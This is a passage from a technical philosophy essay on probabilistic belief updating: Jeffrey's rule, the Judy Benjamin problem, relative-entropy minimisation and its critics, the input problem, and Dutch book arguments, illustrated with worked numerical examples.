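Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, had already treated the choice of measure as the main difficulty. According to Eva and colleagues, the 1986 paper compared minimising relative entropy with minimising two other measures that also lead to Jeffrey's rule on a partition, and each gave a different answer for Judy. Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman saw no principled reason to choose one over the others.

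### Should Judy become more confident of Blue?

Van Fraassen joked that Judy seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking, because the more likely she is to be in the enemy headquarters area, given that she is in Red, the surer she becomes that she is in Blue. Her probability for Blue rises to 0.533 when the officer says 3/4, and would have risen to 0.578 if he had said 7/8. It would also have risen to 0.533 if he had assigned the 3/4 to the Second Company area instead of the headquarters area, so a soldier who expected one message or the other could predict the rise before the radio call.

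Williams defended the result in correspondence with van Fraassen, who added the point to his paper in a footnote. Let q be the chance of the headquarters area given Red. If q is 1, the message is equivalent to "Judy is not in the Red Second Company area". Ordinary conditioning then leaves three equally probable areas, two of them in Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. If her probability for Blue should change smoothly as q increases, it must start rising before q reaches 1.

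| q | Blue, minimising KL(Q‖P) | Blue, minimising KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| 0.875 | 0.578 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | No minimum: every candidate is infinitely far away |

This is the best argument for the rise. Eva and colleagues state that minimising KL(P‖Q) also gives conditioning when q is 1, but in that case every candidate has infinite divergence. To get conditioning, Judy would have to remove the excluded area first and minimise over what remains. Her probability for Blue would then jump from 0.5 to 0.667 as q moved from just below 1 to 1. It is hard to see why the difference between near-certainty and certainty should matter so much.

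The continuity argument assumes, however, that 2/3 is the right answer when q is 1. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares this limiting case with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty is woken on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Two results and two days make four combinations, and her being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", just as the message to Judy rules out one of four areas. Bovens concluded that Judy's probability for Red should change, but later withdrew the analysis in a paper with José Luis Ferreira.

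In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2009, published as an article in 2011), Douven and Romeijn question the limiting case with another example. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at the Westcliff hotel at sunset tomorrow, and expect to sit inside if it rains. Marian then learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that they can't have their drinks there if it rains. Sarah should now give "rain and drinks" a probability of zero, but it would be absurd for her to think rain less likely.

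Conditioning only on "rain and drinks won't both happen" would have that absurd effect. Suppose Sarah gave rain a probability of 0.4 and thought the drinks had a 0.9 chance of going ahead whatever the weather. Ruling out "rain and drinks" removes 0.36 of her probability, all of it from rain. The probability of rain falls from 0.4 to 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06.

Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah learns more than that from Marian's statement. She also learns that something will stop them from sitting inside if it rains, and she regards this as independent of the weather. If she conditions on that fact as well, her probability for rain stays at 0.4. This reply defends conditioning but weakens Williams's argument, because even in the limiting case the effect on the probability of the condition depends on what else the speaker conveys. So 2/3 is right for Judy only if she learns nothing except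 that she isn't in one of the areas.

Other examples also show that learning a conditional can make someone more or less confident in its antecedent. In one that Eva and colleagues take from Douven and Dietz, Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit and later hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. He should become more confident that she passed. In a detective case from Douven and Romeijn, a jeweller was shot and robbed, possibly by different people. Kate suspects that Henry may be the robber but doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes less confident that Henry was the robber.

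### Can another rule settle the matter?

Douven and Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve Judy's problem after all. They start with three requirements: her new odds between the two Red areas should be 3 to 1, her probability for Red should stay at 0.5, and her other opinions should stay the same given Blue and given each Red area. The first two requirements fix the new marginals for a partition with three cells, which are 0.5 for Blue, 0.375 for Red headquarters and 0.125 for Red Second Company. The third is rigidity for that partition, so Jeffrey's rule applies. Richard Bradley had proposed the same procedure as a separate rule, called Adams conditioning:

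Q(A) = P(Blue) P(A|Blue) + the sum over the Red areas R1 and R2 of P(Red) Q(Ri|Red) P(A|Ri).

Judy would get the same result by minimising KL(P‖Q). But Douven and Romeijn don't recommend doing that in every case, because it would prevent Kate from becoming less suspicious of Henry. Instead, they suggest a Hellinger distance with a weight for each possibility, where a high weight means the person is reluctant to change that possibility's probability.

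The weights can greatly change the result. In one of Douven and Romeijn's examples, a person starts with a probability of 0.8 for the condition and 0.2 for the consequence, then learns that, if the condition is true, the odds in favour of the consequence are 3 to 1. With equal weights, the two probabilities become about 0.71 and 0.68. If the possibilities in which the consequence is true have a hundred times the weight of the others, the new probabilities are about 0.13 and 0.20. Douven and Romeijn accept that there may be no rule for choosing the weights and that the choice may be partly an art. That seems right, but it means that the distance function reflects the person's judgment about what should change and doesn't justify it.

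Eva and colleagues argue that a single rule, minimising KL(P‖Q), should cover every case. They first require the rule to agree with Jeffrey's rule, and take this as a reason to minimise an f-divergence. They then require it to minimise expected inaccuracy under a proper score, one by which people always expect their own probabilities to be the most accurate. KL(P‖Q), which corresponds to the logarithmic score, is the only f-divergence that meets this second requirement. Judy should therefore keep her probability for Blue at 0.5.

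They also separate what a message means from how to update on it. In a case like Kate's, they can say that the inspector's remark conveys more than a new conditional probability. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the rule difficult to test, since we can attribute any awkward result to an incomplete account of the message. And because their argument assumes Jeffrey's rule, it can't also justify that rule.

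Some still defend the original principle. Stefan Lukits argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports it, and that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. According to Eva and colleagues, Vasudevan justifies minimising KL(Q‖P) by assuming that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. By contrast, Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern argue in *Probability Update* (1997) that Judy can use simple conditioning and get 0.5, which agrees fully with intuition. Eva and colleagues also mention Huisman's proposal that Judy should have no precise probability.

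### What this means for Jeffrey's rule

One argument for Jeffrey's rule is that we should always choose the distribution with the smallest KL(Q‖P), which on a partition is the one the rule gives. Anyone who makes this argument must also accept 0.533 for Judy. If they find that answer unacceptable, they have to give up the general principle, and with it this argument for the rule.

Rejecting the principle wouldn't show that Jeffrey's rule is wrong. Rigidity can be a reasonable judgment about a piece of cloth whatever we decide about Judy. Together with the new marginals, it implies the rule. But limiting the principle to single partitions wouldn't save the argument, because the limited principle requires only rigidity and so can't support rigidity.

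Reversing the arguments of the relative entropy gives 0.5 for Judy and still leads to Jeffrey's rule when all the new marginals are positive. But it gives no answer when evidence makes a proposition certain, and it violates Shore and Johnson's requirement of system independence.

A defender of the principle could instead say that the problem leaves out a constraint. The officer tells Judy that he doesn't know whether she is in Red. If she takes this to mean that the message is no evidence either way, she can require her probability for Red to stay at 0.5. The constraints then fix the probability of every cell in a partition, so minimising KL(Q‖P) or any other divergence in the table gives 0.5 for Blue. Similarly, someone who judges that the ratio of 16 between snow and delays should stay the same can add that as a constraint, and only one of the candidates in the snow example satisfies it.

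This is a good reply, but the shopkeeper who noticed the finer weave could say the same. Judy has to decide which of her opinions the message leaves alone. Once she decides that her probability for Red is one of them, she has her answer without minimising a divergence.

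## Does the rule agree with conditioning on the fact that the evidence arrived?

Judy Benjamin had to decide which of her opinions the message left unchanged. One way to decide is to treat the arrival of the evidence as an event and condition on it. Let C now stand for the event that you have a particular experience, such as seeing the cloth look greenish by candlelight, and suppose you already had probabilities involving C. Ordinary conditioning on C then gives a new probability for every proposition, which you can compare with the one from Jeffrey's rule.

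### When the two answers agree

By the law of total probability, conditioning on C gives

P(A|C) = sum over i of P(Ei|C) P(A|Ei and C).

Jeffrey's rule gives the sum of ai P(A|Ei). The two agree for every proposition A exactly when

1. ai = P(Ei|C) for every cell, and
2. P(A|Ei and C) = P(A|Ei) for every A and every cell with a positive new probability.

The two conditions make the sums equal. Conversely, suppose the sums are equal for every A. Taking A to be a cell Ej gives P(Ej|C) = aj, which is the first condition. Replacing A with "A and Ej" leaves only the term for Ej, so aj P(A|Ej and C) = aj P(A|Ej), and dividing by aj gives the second condition.

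The second condition means that once you know which cell is true, the experience gives you no further information about A. This is a reason for rigidity that doesn't involve a measure of closeness. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* states the condition in a form that is easier to check. If the new marginals are right, Jeffrey's rule agrees with conditioning on C exactly when, within each cell, C is equally likely at every possibility. By Bayes' theorem, conditioning multiplies P(w) by P(C|w)/P(C), and this factor is the same throughout a cell only if P(C|w) is.

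Suppose that cloth looks this way by candlelight 70% of the time if it is green, 25% if it is blue and 3.75% if it is violet, whether or not it will sell. The prior probability of this appearance, C, is then 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.0375 = 0.30. Conditioning on C gives probabilities of 0.70 for green, 0.25 for blue, 0.05 for violet and 0.42 for a sale, the same as Jeffrey's rule.

Now suppose the shopkeeper hears about the colour from a seller in the shop instead of looking. The report leads to the same colour probabilities, but the seller is also eager to put the cloth on display, which suggests that a customer has asked for green. The chance of a sale given green rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Conditioning on the whole report gives

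0.70 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.56,

while Jeffrey's rule still gives 0.42. The distribution with 0.42 is also still the closest to the prior among those with the new colour probabilities, with a relative entropy of 0.444 against 0.500. It is the wrong answer here because the seller's eagerness is evidence about sales as well as colour.

### How the evidence was selected

The seller's manner needn't give anything away for this to happen. Suppose the seller always speaks in the same flat voice, but mentions green cloth 90% of the time when it is going to sell and 40% of the time when it isn't, because a waiting customer is a reason to bring it up. Among green cloth that the seller mentions, the chance of a sale is

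0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The shopkeeper should therefore ask why this report arrived, as well as what it said about the colour.

*Updating Probabilities* illustrates the problem with a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c. Two of them will die, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If prisoner a conditions only on the fact that b will die, his chance of being spared rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also rise to 1/2 if the jailer named c, so prisoner a could raise it before hearing the answer, which is absurd.

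The mistake is to ignore how the jailer chooses whom to name. If c is spared, the jailer must name b. If a is spared and the jailer picks at random between b and c, he names b only half the time. If we condition on the jailer's naming b, a is therefore half as likely as c to be spared, and a's chance stays at 1/3. No way of choosing would make 1/2 correct for both answers. For it to be correct when the jailer names b, he would have to name b whenever a was spared, and then a would know he was going to die if the jailer named c.

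Statisticians call the condition that fails here "coarsening at random". It is guaranteed to hold for all probabilities only when no two possible reports can both be true, but "b will die" and "c will die" can both be true. Grünwald and Halpern describe the corresponding condition for Jeffrey's rule as even more stringent, and doubt that many interesting cases satisfy it. They give one process that does, which draws a set of new marginals, then a cell with those probabilities, and then a possibility from the prior's distribution within that cell. Evidence produced this way is connected to a sale only through the colour.

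Looking at the cloth by candlelight plausibly meets the condition, since the light it reflects depends on its dye and not on tomorrow's customers. A report from someone who chooses what to say is much less likely to meet it.

### Can any change count as conditioning?

Often you have no prior probability for C. With finitely many possibilities, as noted earlier, your change of mind could still have come from conditioning on some event in a larger space, so long as nothing with a prior probability of zero became possible. Diaconis and Zabell's Theorem 2.1 also covers infinitely many possibilities. Such an event exists if and only if there is a number B such that

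Q(w) ≤ B P(w) for every possibility w.

The bound is necessary because, if Q came from conditioning on C, then P(w) is at least P(w and C) = P(C) Q(w), so the bound holds with B = 1/P(C). Conversely, if the bound holds, you can add a new event C with P(C|w) = Q(w)/(B P(w)), which the bound keeps at or below 1. Conditioning on C then produces Q. For the look by candlelight, the smallest possible B is 7/3. With that B, the new event has probability 1 if the cloth is green, 0.357 if it is blue and 0.054 if it is violet.

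With infinitely many possibilities, the bound can fail even if the relative entropy is small. Suppose the prior gives the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and the new distribution gives them 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, .... The ratio of new to old grows by a third at each step, so no B is large enough, although KL(Q‖P) is only 0.17. Jeffrey's rule on a finite partition avoids this problem because the ratio can't exceed the largest ai/P(Ei).

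The theorem gives Jeffrey's rule little support, however, because its rivals also satisfy the bound. With B = 3.5, the bound holds for the opinions the shopkeeper should have after hearing the eager seller, and for the Euclidean rule's answer.

Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) makes the test more demanding by considering all the opinions you might end up with. A single conditioning model can represent the whole set of possible changes if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible new distributions. This condition is a form of the reflection principle, by which your present opinions should be an average of the opinions you might come to hold. Huttegger takes failure of the condition as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that a change is not a response to evidence and is irrational.

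Jeffrey's rule passes this test if the new marginals average to their prior values. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the cloth will look greenish by candlelight and a 0.7 chance that it will look some other way. For the colours to average to their prior values, the other look must lead to probabilities of 0.129 for green, 0.321 for blue and 0.55 for violet. Jeffrey's rule then gives a sale a probability of 0.42 after the first look and 0.62 after the second, and these average to the prior value, since 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.56. The same holds for every proposition A, because the rule uses the same conditional probabilities P(A|Ei) whatever the new marginals are.

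The philosopher David Lewis thought that an ideal reasoner who never mistakes the evidence should always condition, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people. Huttegger uses the representation to soften this contrast, arguing that if the averages match, someone who follows Jeffrey's rule has an ideal counterpart who conditions. That answers the charge that the rule is incompatible with conditioning. But the counterpart may be conditioning on an invented event, so its existence doesn't show whether the shopkeeper's real experience was relevant to sales.

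### Friedman and Shimony's objection

In 1971, the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony used an averaging argument against the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had introduced for assigning probabilities. The principle selects the most even distribution that fits the information you have. This is the same as minimising KL(Q‖P) from a uniform prior P.

For a die with three sides, numbered 1, 2 and 3, the principle gives each side a probability of 1/3 if you have no other information. If you then learn the die's long-run average score, the principle gives the following probabilities.

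| Average score | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.25 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |

The probability of side 2 falls whatever you learn, unless the average is exactly 2. If you have prior probabilities for the possible averages, your present probability for side 2 should equal the expected value of its new probability. But that expected value is below 1/3 unless you are already certain that the average is 2. The principle therefore combines ignorance about the die with certainty about its long-run average. Friedman and Shimony's example was a physical system whose possible energies are all you know about it. Friedman (1973) restates the result in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, saying that you would have to be certain beforehand that the system's surroundings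 were infinitely hot.

The original argument needed a possible value equal to the overall mean, like side 2 here. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this requirement, so the argument also covers an ordinary die, whose mean of 3.5 is not on any face. For each average you might learn, the principle makes the probability of a value x proportional to an exponential function of x. This curve is strictly convex unless the average is the one you already expected. A mixture of such curves is also strictly convex, so it can't have the same height at three different values of x. But it would need the same height at every value to reproduce the uniform prior. If there are three or more distinct values, you can avoid this contradiction only by being certain of the average in advance.

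In one of several replies defending Jaynes, *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni argued that the result shows consistency with Bayes' equation. In their view, "the expected score is 2" and "I have no reason to favour any side" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman answered that this assumes the principle in dispute. Having evidence that fixes the average at 2 is different from having no evidence about the die.

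Another defender, A. Hobson, accepted the certainty and argued that it was reasonable because the background information doesn't link one throw to another. Shimony points out that the throws are linked because they all use the same die. To be certain of an average of 3.5, you would have to give probability zero to every position of the die's centre of mass that would change the average by favouring some faces. Someone who knows nothing about how the die was made has no grounds for that.

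Williams replies that the distribution minimising relative entropy under a new constraint is not a conditional probability of the old distribution. You haven't conditioned on "the average is 2.5", so the law that conditional probabilities average to the prior doesn't apply. Jaynes similarly denied that the proposition Friedman and Shimony conditioned on had a well-defined probability.

This reply works if you have no opinion about which constraint you will learn. It is less convincing for the die, because most people can give some probability to its being loaded. Once you have such opinions, conditioning on the average gives an answer, and anyone who prefers the minimum-entropy answer has to explain why the opinions don't count.

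### Deceptive updating

Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, give a version of the objection that doesn't need probabilities for the possible constraints. They call a method deceptive if there is some proposition whose probability goes down whenever you learn something that changes any of your opinions. They prove that minimising KL(Q‖P) is deceptive whenever the evidence fixes the probability of one proposition given another, as in Judy's case.

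As in the Judy Benjamin problem, changing your opinions given the condition adds less relative entropy if the condition is less likely, so minimizing relative entropy always lowers the condition's probability.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had already proved this, but Gaifman and Vasudevan's proof also covers other measures, including chi-squared divergence. Their proof doesn't cover KL(P‖Q), and minimizing that divergence leaves the probability of the condition unchanged.

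Judy's probability of being in Red territory was 0.5 before the message and 0.467 after it. Suppose she pays 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if she is in Red, then sells it after the message for 0.467. She loses 0.033 whether or not she is in Red. A message giving any other odds between the two Red areas would lower her price for the ticket or leave it unchanged, so she can tell before the message arrives that she might lose money on the ticket and can't gain any.

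Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, rejects betting arguments of this kind, arguing that in some circumstances a bettor can exploit an agent no matter how the agent's beliefs change. But Gaifman and Vasudevan's main point doesn't depend on bets. Judy has a reason to listen to the message only if she takes seriously the possibility that it will change her mind, and in that case she already has a reason to put Red below 0.5.

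They also describe someone choosing initial probabilities for a bag of apples and pears, some of them expensive. If he is about to learn what proportion of the apples are expensive, minimisation will make him think an apple less likely than a pear, or equally likely. If he instead asks what proportion of the pears are expensive, minimisation will make him favour an apple. He can therefore control which fruit he favours by choosing which proportion to ask about.

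For constraints on averages, the objection is less general. Starting from equal probabilities on an ordinary die, learning any average except 3.5 lowers the probability of "2, 3, 4 or 5" below 2/3, so the method is deceptive. With a three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 4, no event's probability falls for every new average, although Shimony's theorem still applies. Gaifman and Vasudevan's example of a non-deceptive case, a six-sided die with a 7 in place of the 6, is mistaken, because learning any new average lowers the probability of "2, 4 or 5" below 1/2.

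### Do these objections reach Jeffrey's rule?

Friedman and Shimony's argument doesn't show that Jeffrey's rule disagrees with conditioning on the fact that the evidence arrived. If a quantity has only two possible values, learning its average fixes the probability of each, and minimising relative entropy gives Jeffrey's rule on a two-cell partition. Shimony's proof doesn't cover this case because it requires a third value. For a partition with more cells, the earlier example of the two looks shows how to satisfy the averaging requirement. The possible new marginals have to average to the old ones, and the rest of the requirement then follows.

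Gaifman and Vasudevan likewise describe Jeffrey's rule as non-deceptive. A person could still use it incoherently. If a shopkeeper knew that candlelight always made cloth look greener, and raised the probability of green after every look, the initial 0.30 for green would have been too low. But the fault would lie in the marginals, and any other way of updating on them would have it too.

Minimising relative entropy can disagree with conditioning on the evidence's arrival when the evidence concerns two overlapping propositions. In the example of the snow and the late train, minimisation kept the ratio that measures their association at 16. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that your evidence will lead to probabilities of 0.8 for snow and 0.3 for a late train. For your opinions to average to the prior, the average of your opinions in the other nine tenths of cases must have a ratio of about 29.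 If only one other report is possible, minimisation can't give the right answer for both reports, because it would keep the ratio at 16 each time.

Grünwald and Halpern prove this for any two possible reports of this form, when every combination of the two propositions has a positive prior probability. For both reports, minimisation agrees with conditioning only if each report reduces to a case of Jeffrey's rule. A report does so when updating on one of its two new probabilities automatically produces the other.

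Like Judy's case, these results count against the general principle but not against Jeffrey's rule. They do not affect the justification that C is irrelevant given each cell.

### Which principle is basic?

Friedman, Shimony and Seidenfeld treat conditioning as the standard and reject the minimum-entropy answer where it differs. Williamson argues the opposite. He shows that maximising entropy agrees with conditioning on a proposition e if four conditions hold: e belongs to the space of possibilities, its only effect on the constraints is to make e certain, the resulting constraints are consistent, and the old distribution conditional on e still satisfies the old constraints. Where one of these conditions fails, he thinks maximising entropy should take precedence over conditioning. For example, if e is the statement that the physical chance of rain is 0.8, it requires a degree of belief of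 0.8 in rain as well as certainty of e, so he holds that conditioning on e is safe only if it also gives rain a probability of 0.8.

At each stage, Williamson's method finds the most even distribution that fits all the current evidence. It doesn't start from the previous distribution, so it differs slightly from the method that leads to Jeffrey's rule. If the shopkeeper's evidence includes sales records that fix the chances of a sale at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three colours, the probability of a sale after the look by candlelight is 0.42. If those chances were only the shopkeeper's opinions, they would not constrain the new distribution, and the probability of a sale would be 0.5 for every colour. Under this method, rigidity depends on having evidence for the conditional probabilities, which is a stronger requirement than Jeffrey's.

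Jaynes is a less straightforward ally than his role in the dispute suggests. According to Gaifman and Vasudevan, he used maximum entropy to choose a prior and then updated it by conditioning. If the data later showed that he had left out a physical influence, he discarded the prior and chose another. He held that a statement about a distribution could serve as a constraint but could not be conditioned on, because it describes no event in the space. He also wanted a physical reason for each constraint. For a die, hollowing out the spots shifts the centre of mass, which makes the average score a natural quantity to constrain. Requiring such a reason avoids the problem of the man with the bag of fruit, who had no reason to prefer one question to the other.

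The physicist Ariel Caticha regards minimising relative entropy as the general method and conditioning as a special case. In an abstract quoted in the LessWrong post *putting in the numbers*, he distinguishes four kinds of constraint and blames confusion between them for errors and paradoxes, including Friedman and Shimony's. One danger he discusses is replacing an expected value with a sample average. This is less dangerous with a lot of data. *Updating Probabilities* notes that when the constraint is the observed average of many trials, minimising relative entropy gives nearly the same answer as conditioning on that average.

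In the eager seller example, the two sides can agree. If the shopkeeper has prior probabilities for hearing the report, C is in the space of possibilities and the evidence makes it certain. The closest distribution with Q(C) = 1 is the one obtained by conditioning on C, so the probability of a sale is 0.56 under both principles. Minimisation gives 0.42 only if the shopkeeper leaves C out and uses the report only to update the colour probabilities. This favours conditioning on C as the standard for judging Jeffrey's rule when the necessary probabilities are available. A defender of minimum information can accept that standard, since using all the evidence is also part of the principle. Someone without a prior over C must get the new marginals another way and judge directly whether the experience bears on anything besides the cells.

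## Where do the new probabilities come from, and what else supports the rule?

A shopkeeper with no prior probability for "the cloth looks like this by candlelight" can't reach 0.70 for green by conditioning on the look. Jeffrey's rule doesn't supply that figure either, because it takes the new marginals as given. Philosophers call the question of how an experience should determine them the input problem. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* describes someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will soon collapse. If nothing in this person's earlier beliefs connected tea leaves with the market, the new belief is irrational. But the person still follows Jeffrey's rule if they give a collapse its new probability and keep all probabilities conditional on "collapse" and "no collapse" unchanged.

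### Separating the experience from the prior

The new probabilities should depend on the old ones as well as on the experience. A shopkeeper who has already read "green" on the invoice should be surer of green after looking than one who expected violet. So the simplest answer, that an experience gives everyone who has it the same new marginals, can't be right.

Field's 1978 proposal avoids this by letting the sensory stimulus fix the Bayes factor instead of the new probability. The look by candlelight took the odds on green from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of about 5.4. A second shopkeeper who started with a probability of 0.60 for green would end up at 0.89 after the same look, because the same factor would multiply the second shopkeeper's prior odds.

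Garber objected in 1980 that Field's rule gives the wrong result when the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room raises your probability that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by a factor of 8/3. If you glance again and have the same experience, Field's rule raises the probability to 0.64. A third glance raises it to 0.83 and a tenth to more than 0.999, although you have learned nothing since the first. You could say that the later glances have a factor of 1, but the factor would then depend on what you had already seen as well as on the stimulus.

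*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that the stimulus and your current beliefs together are not enough to determine the factor. After the first glance, your probability for green is 0.4. Someone else might also be at 0.4 because of a quite different experience, and for that person the glance should count. To tell the two cases apart, your beliefs would have to include a precise description of your first experience, which Jeffrey says people usually can't give. The essay concludes that there is probably no general way to calculate the new marginals from the prior and the experience, as long as beliefs are only about ordinary things like cloth and lamps.

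This seems right if a solution has to give an exact number for every case. But you can remember that you looked at the same tablecloth a moment ago in the same light, even if you can't describe how it looked, and that ordinary belief is a good reason to ignore the second glance.

### Weisberg's dilemma

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Jonathan Weisberg argued from two plausible claims that the input problem has no solution. The first is that the order of two experiences often shouldn't matter. The second, which he calls holism, is that how much an experience supports a belief depends on your background beliefs.

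Suppose you look at the cloth and also discover that the lamp has a coloured bulb. Wagner's theorem about Bayes factors implies that, under weak conditions, the order of two updates by Jeffrey's rule makes no difference only if each update has the same factors whether it comes first or second. But if you find out about the bulb first, the look should raise your confidence that the cloth is green much less. If holism is true, the look's factor therefore depends on whether you already know about the bulb, and so the order of the updates matters.

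The argument assumes that an experience always changes the probabilities of the same partition. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* rejects this assumption. If you know that the cloth is green but don't know what the light is like, looking at the cloth may directly change only your opinion about the light. The essay also points out that Wagner's theorem doesn't cover Garber's example, because both glances in that example concern a single partition.

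Weisberg's second argument is about evidence that arrives later. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.3 that the cloth is green and 0.1 that the bulb is coloured, and regard the two as independent. After you look at the cloth, your probability for green is 0.7. If you apply Jeffrey's rule to the partition "green" and "not green", the two remain independent, so learning that the bulb is coloured can't lower your probability for green (third column of the table). The last column shows a more sensible response, in which the look is evidence about the cloth only if the bulb is normal.

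| | Prior | Rule with two cells | Rule with four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, normal bulb | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Green, coloured bulb | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Not green, normal bulb | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Not green, coloured bulb | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probability of green if the bulb turns out to be coloured | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies the rule to a partition for which rigidity fails. Before the look at the cloth, the probability of a coloured bulb was 0.1 whether or not the cloth was green. In the last column, it is 0.04 if the cloth is green and 0.23 if it isn't. If the cells are the four combinations of cloth and bulb, Jeffrey's rule gives the later discovery its proper effect. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that such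 cases are a problem for the rule.

This reply is correct, but it makes the rule harder to use. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* notes that the cells may also have to cover whether your eyes are working and whether you are dreaming. Jeffrey's case against ordinary conditioning was that nobody can state a proposition detailed enough to condition on, and a suitable partition may be almost as hard to state. How detailed the partition must be depends on the question. If the bulb has nothing to do with customers, a partition into colours is enough to find the probability of a sale. But it gives wrong answers to questions about the bulb, and also when later evidence bears on the bulb.

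Choosing the closest distribution doesn't help here. If the only constraint is that green has a probability of 0.7, minimising relative entropy gives the two-cell answer, 0.339, rather than the better four-cell answer, 0.377. You can get the better answer by entering all four new marginals, but to do that you must already have worked out what the look implies about the cloth and the bulb. Jeffrey denied that closeness results justify his rule. He thought they confirm that our measures of closeness are adequate, and that they matter because they suggest what to do when rigidity fails for every useful partition.

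Other philosophers have responded by changing the rule or the space of possibilities. Gallow accepts Weisberg's criticism and says the problem arises because some evidence depends on theory, as the look depends on a theory about the bulb. His alternative rule reduces to conditioning when the evidence doesn't depend on theory. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, adds an "imaginary" dimension to the space of possibilities and argues that experience makes propositions in this dimension certain. A person can then condition on these propositions, although they aren't about the ordinary world.

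When the evidence is another person's opinion, requiring that the order of updates not matter can help determine the new probabilities to use in Jeffrey's rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a person who is 40% confident of something and reads a columnist who is 80% confident. The person will also read a second columnist on another topic and use Jeffrey's rule to adjust related opinions. If the order of reading shouldn't matter, averaging the two probabilities is a bad policy, because the Bayes factor then depends on the starting probability. Averaging would move the person from 0.4 to 0.6, a Bayes factor of 2.25, but if the second column had already brought them to 0.5, it would move them to 0.65, a factor of only 1.86.

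Multiplying your odds by the columnist's odds avoids this. The columnist's odds are 4 to 1, so your probability rises from 0.4 to 0.73. The factor is 4 regardless of what you read first. This is Field's idea applied to testimony, and Garber's objection applies here too. Reading the same column twice shouldn't count twice, and neither should reading two columns copied from the same source.

### Judgement as the source

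Isaac Levi criticised Jeffrey's approach early on, in *Probability Kinematics* (1967). In Levi's theory of knowledge, a person's degrees of belief should follow from the propositions they fully accept, so a change in probability is justified only if it comes from accepting a new proposition.

Jeffrey held that the new probabilities come from judgement, and that people can judge well without being able to say what they are responding to. One worry is that this makes any opinion acceptable as long as it satisfies the probability axioms. Jeffrey replied that it is legal to wear chain mail on a city bus, but hardly anyone does, because people dress as they think the occasion requires. Similarly, people generally can't adopt an opinion just because they would like to.

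He also showed how judgement can give an exact probability without conditioning. Suppose the shopkeeper knows that 7 of the last 10 pieces that looked like this by candlelight were green, but doesn't know which 7. The shopkeeper judges all eleven pieces, including the new one, equally likely to be green, with some probability x. The expected number of green pieces among the first ten is the sum of their probabilities, 10x. The shopkeeper knows that 7 of them were green, so 10x = 7 and x = 0.7. Jeffrey calls the general principle de Finetti's law of small numbers.

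The new marginals needn't be exact either, because Jeffrey allows a state of belief to be a set of distributions. If the shopkeeper can say only that the probability of violet is between 0.02 and 0.10, applying the rule to every distribution in the set gives a probability of a sale between 0.408 and 0.44.

The record of past pieces shows that some inputs can have better support than others. The tea-leaf reader could keep a record too, and would presumably find that the leaves predicted nothing. But the calculation depends on judging the new piece to be like the old ones, and that judgement doesn't come from any rule about probabilities. Jeffrey's defence convincingly explains how competent people reach their inputs, but it gives little help in judging whether a particular input is good.

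### Betting against people who break the rule

A separate argument supports the step from the new marginals to the rest of the new probabilities without measuring closeness. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to the person who accepts them but together lose that person money whatever happens. In *Coherence*, Skyrms describes a bookmaker who values a contract on the horse Stewball at one ounce of gold and the same contract on Molly at one ounce, but values at four ounces a contract that pays if either horse wins. A customer can buy the first two for two ounces and sell the bookmaker the third for four. The payouts cancel, so the customer gains two ounces whatever the result.

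David Lewis extended the method to changes of belief, arguing that people are open to a Dutch book if they plan to update on evidence they are certain of in any way other than conditioning. *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (Armendt, 1980) gave a Dutch book argument for Jeffrey's rule.

Suppose you plan to lower your probability of a sale given that the cloth is green from 0.4 to 0.3 after looking at the cloth, whatever colour probabilities you end up with. A bettor who knows your plan offers you three deals.

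1. Before the look, you pay 0.40 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the cloth is green and sells, and that refunds the 0.40 if it isn't green.
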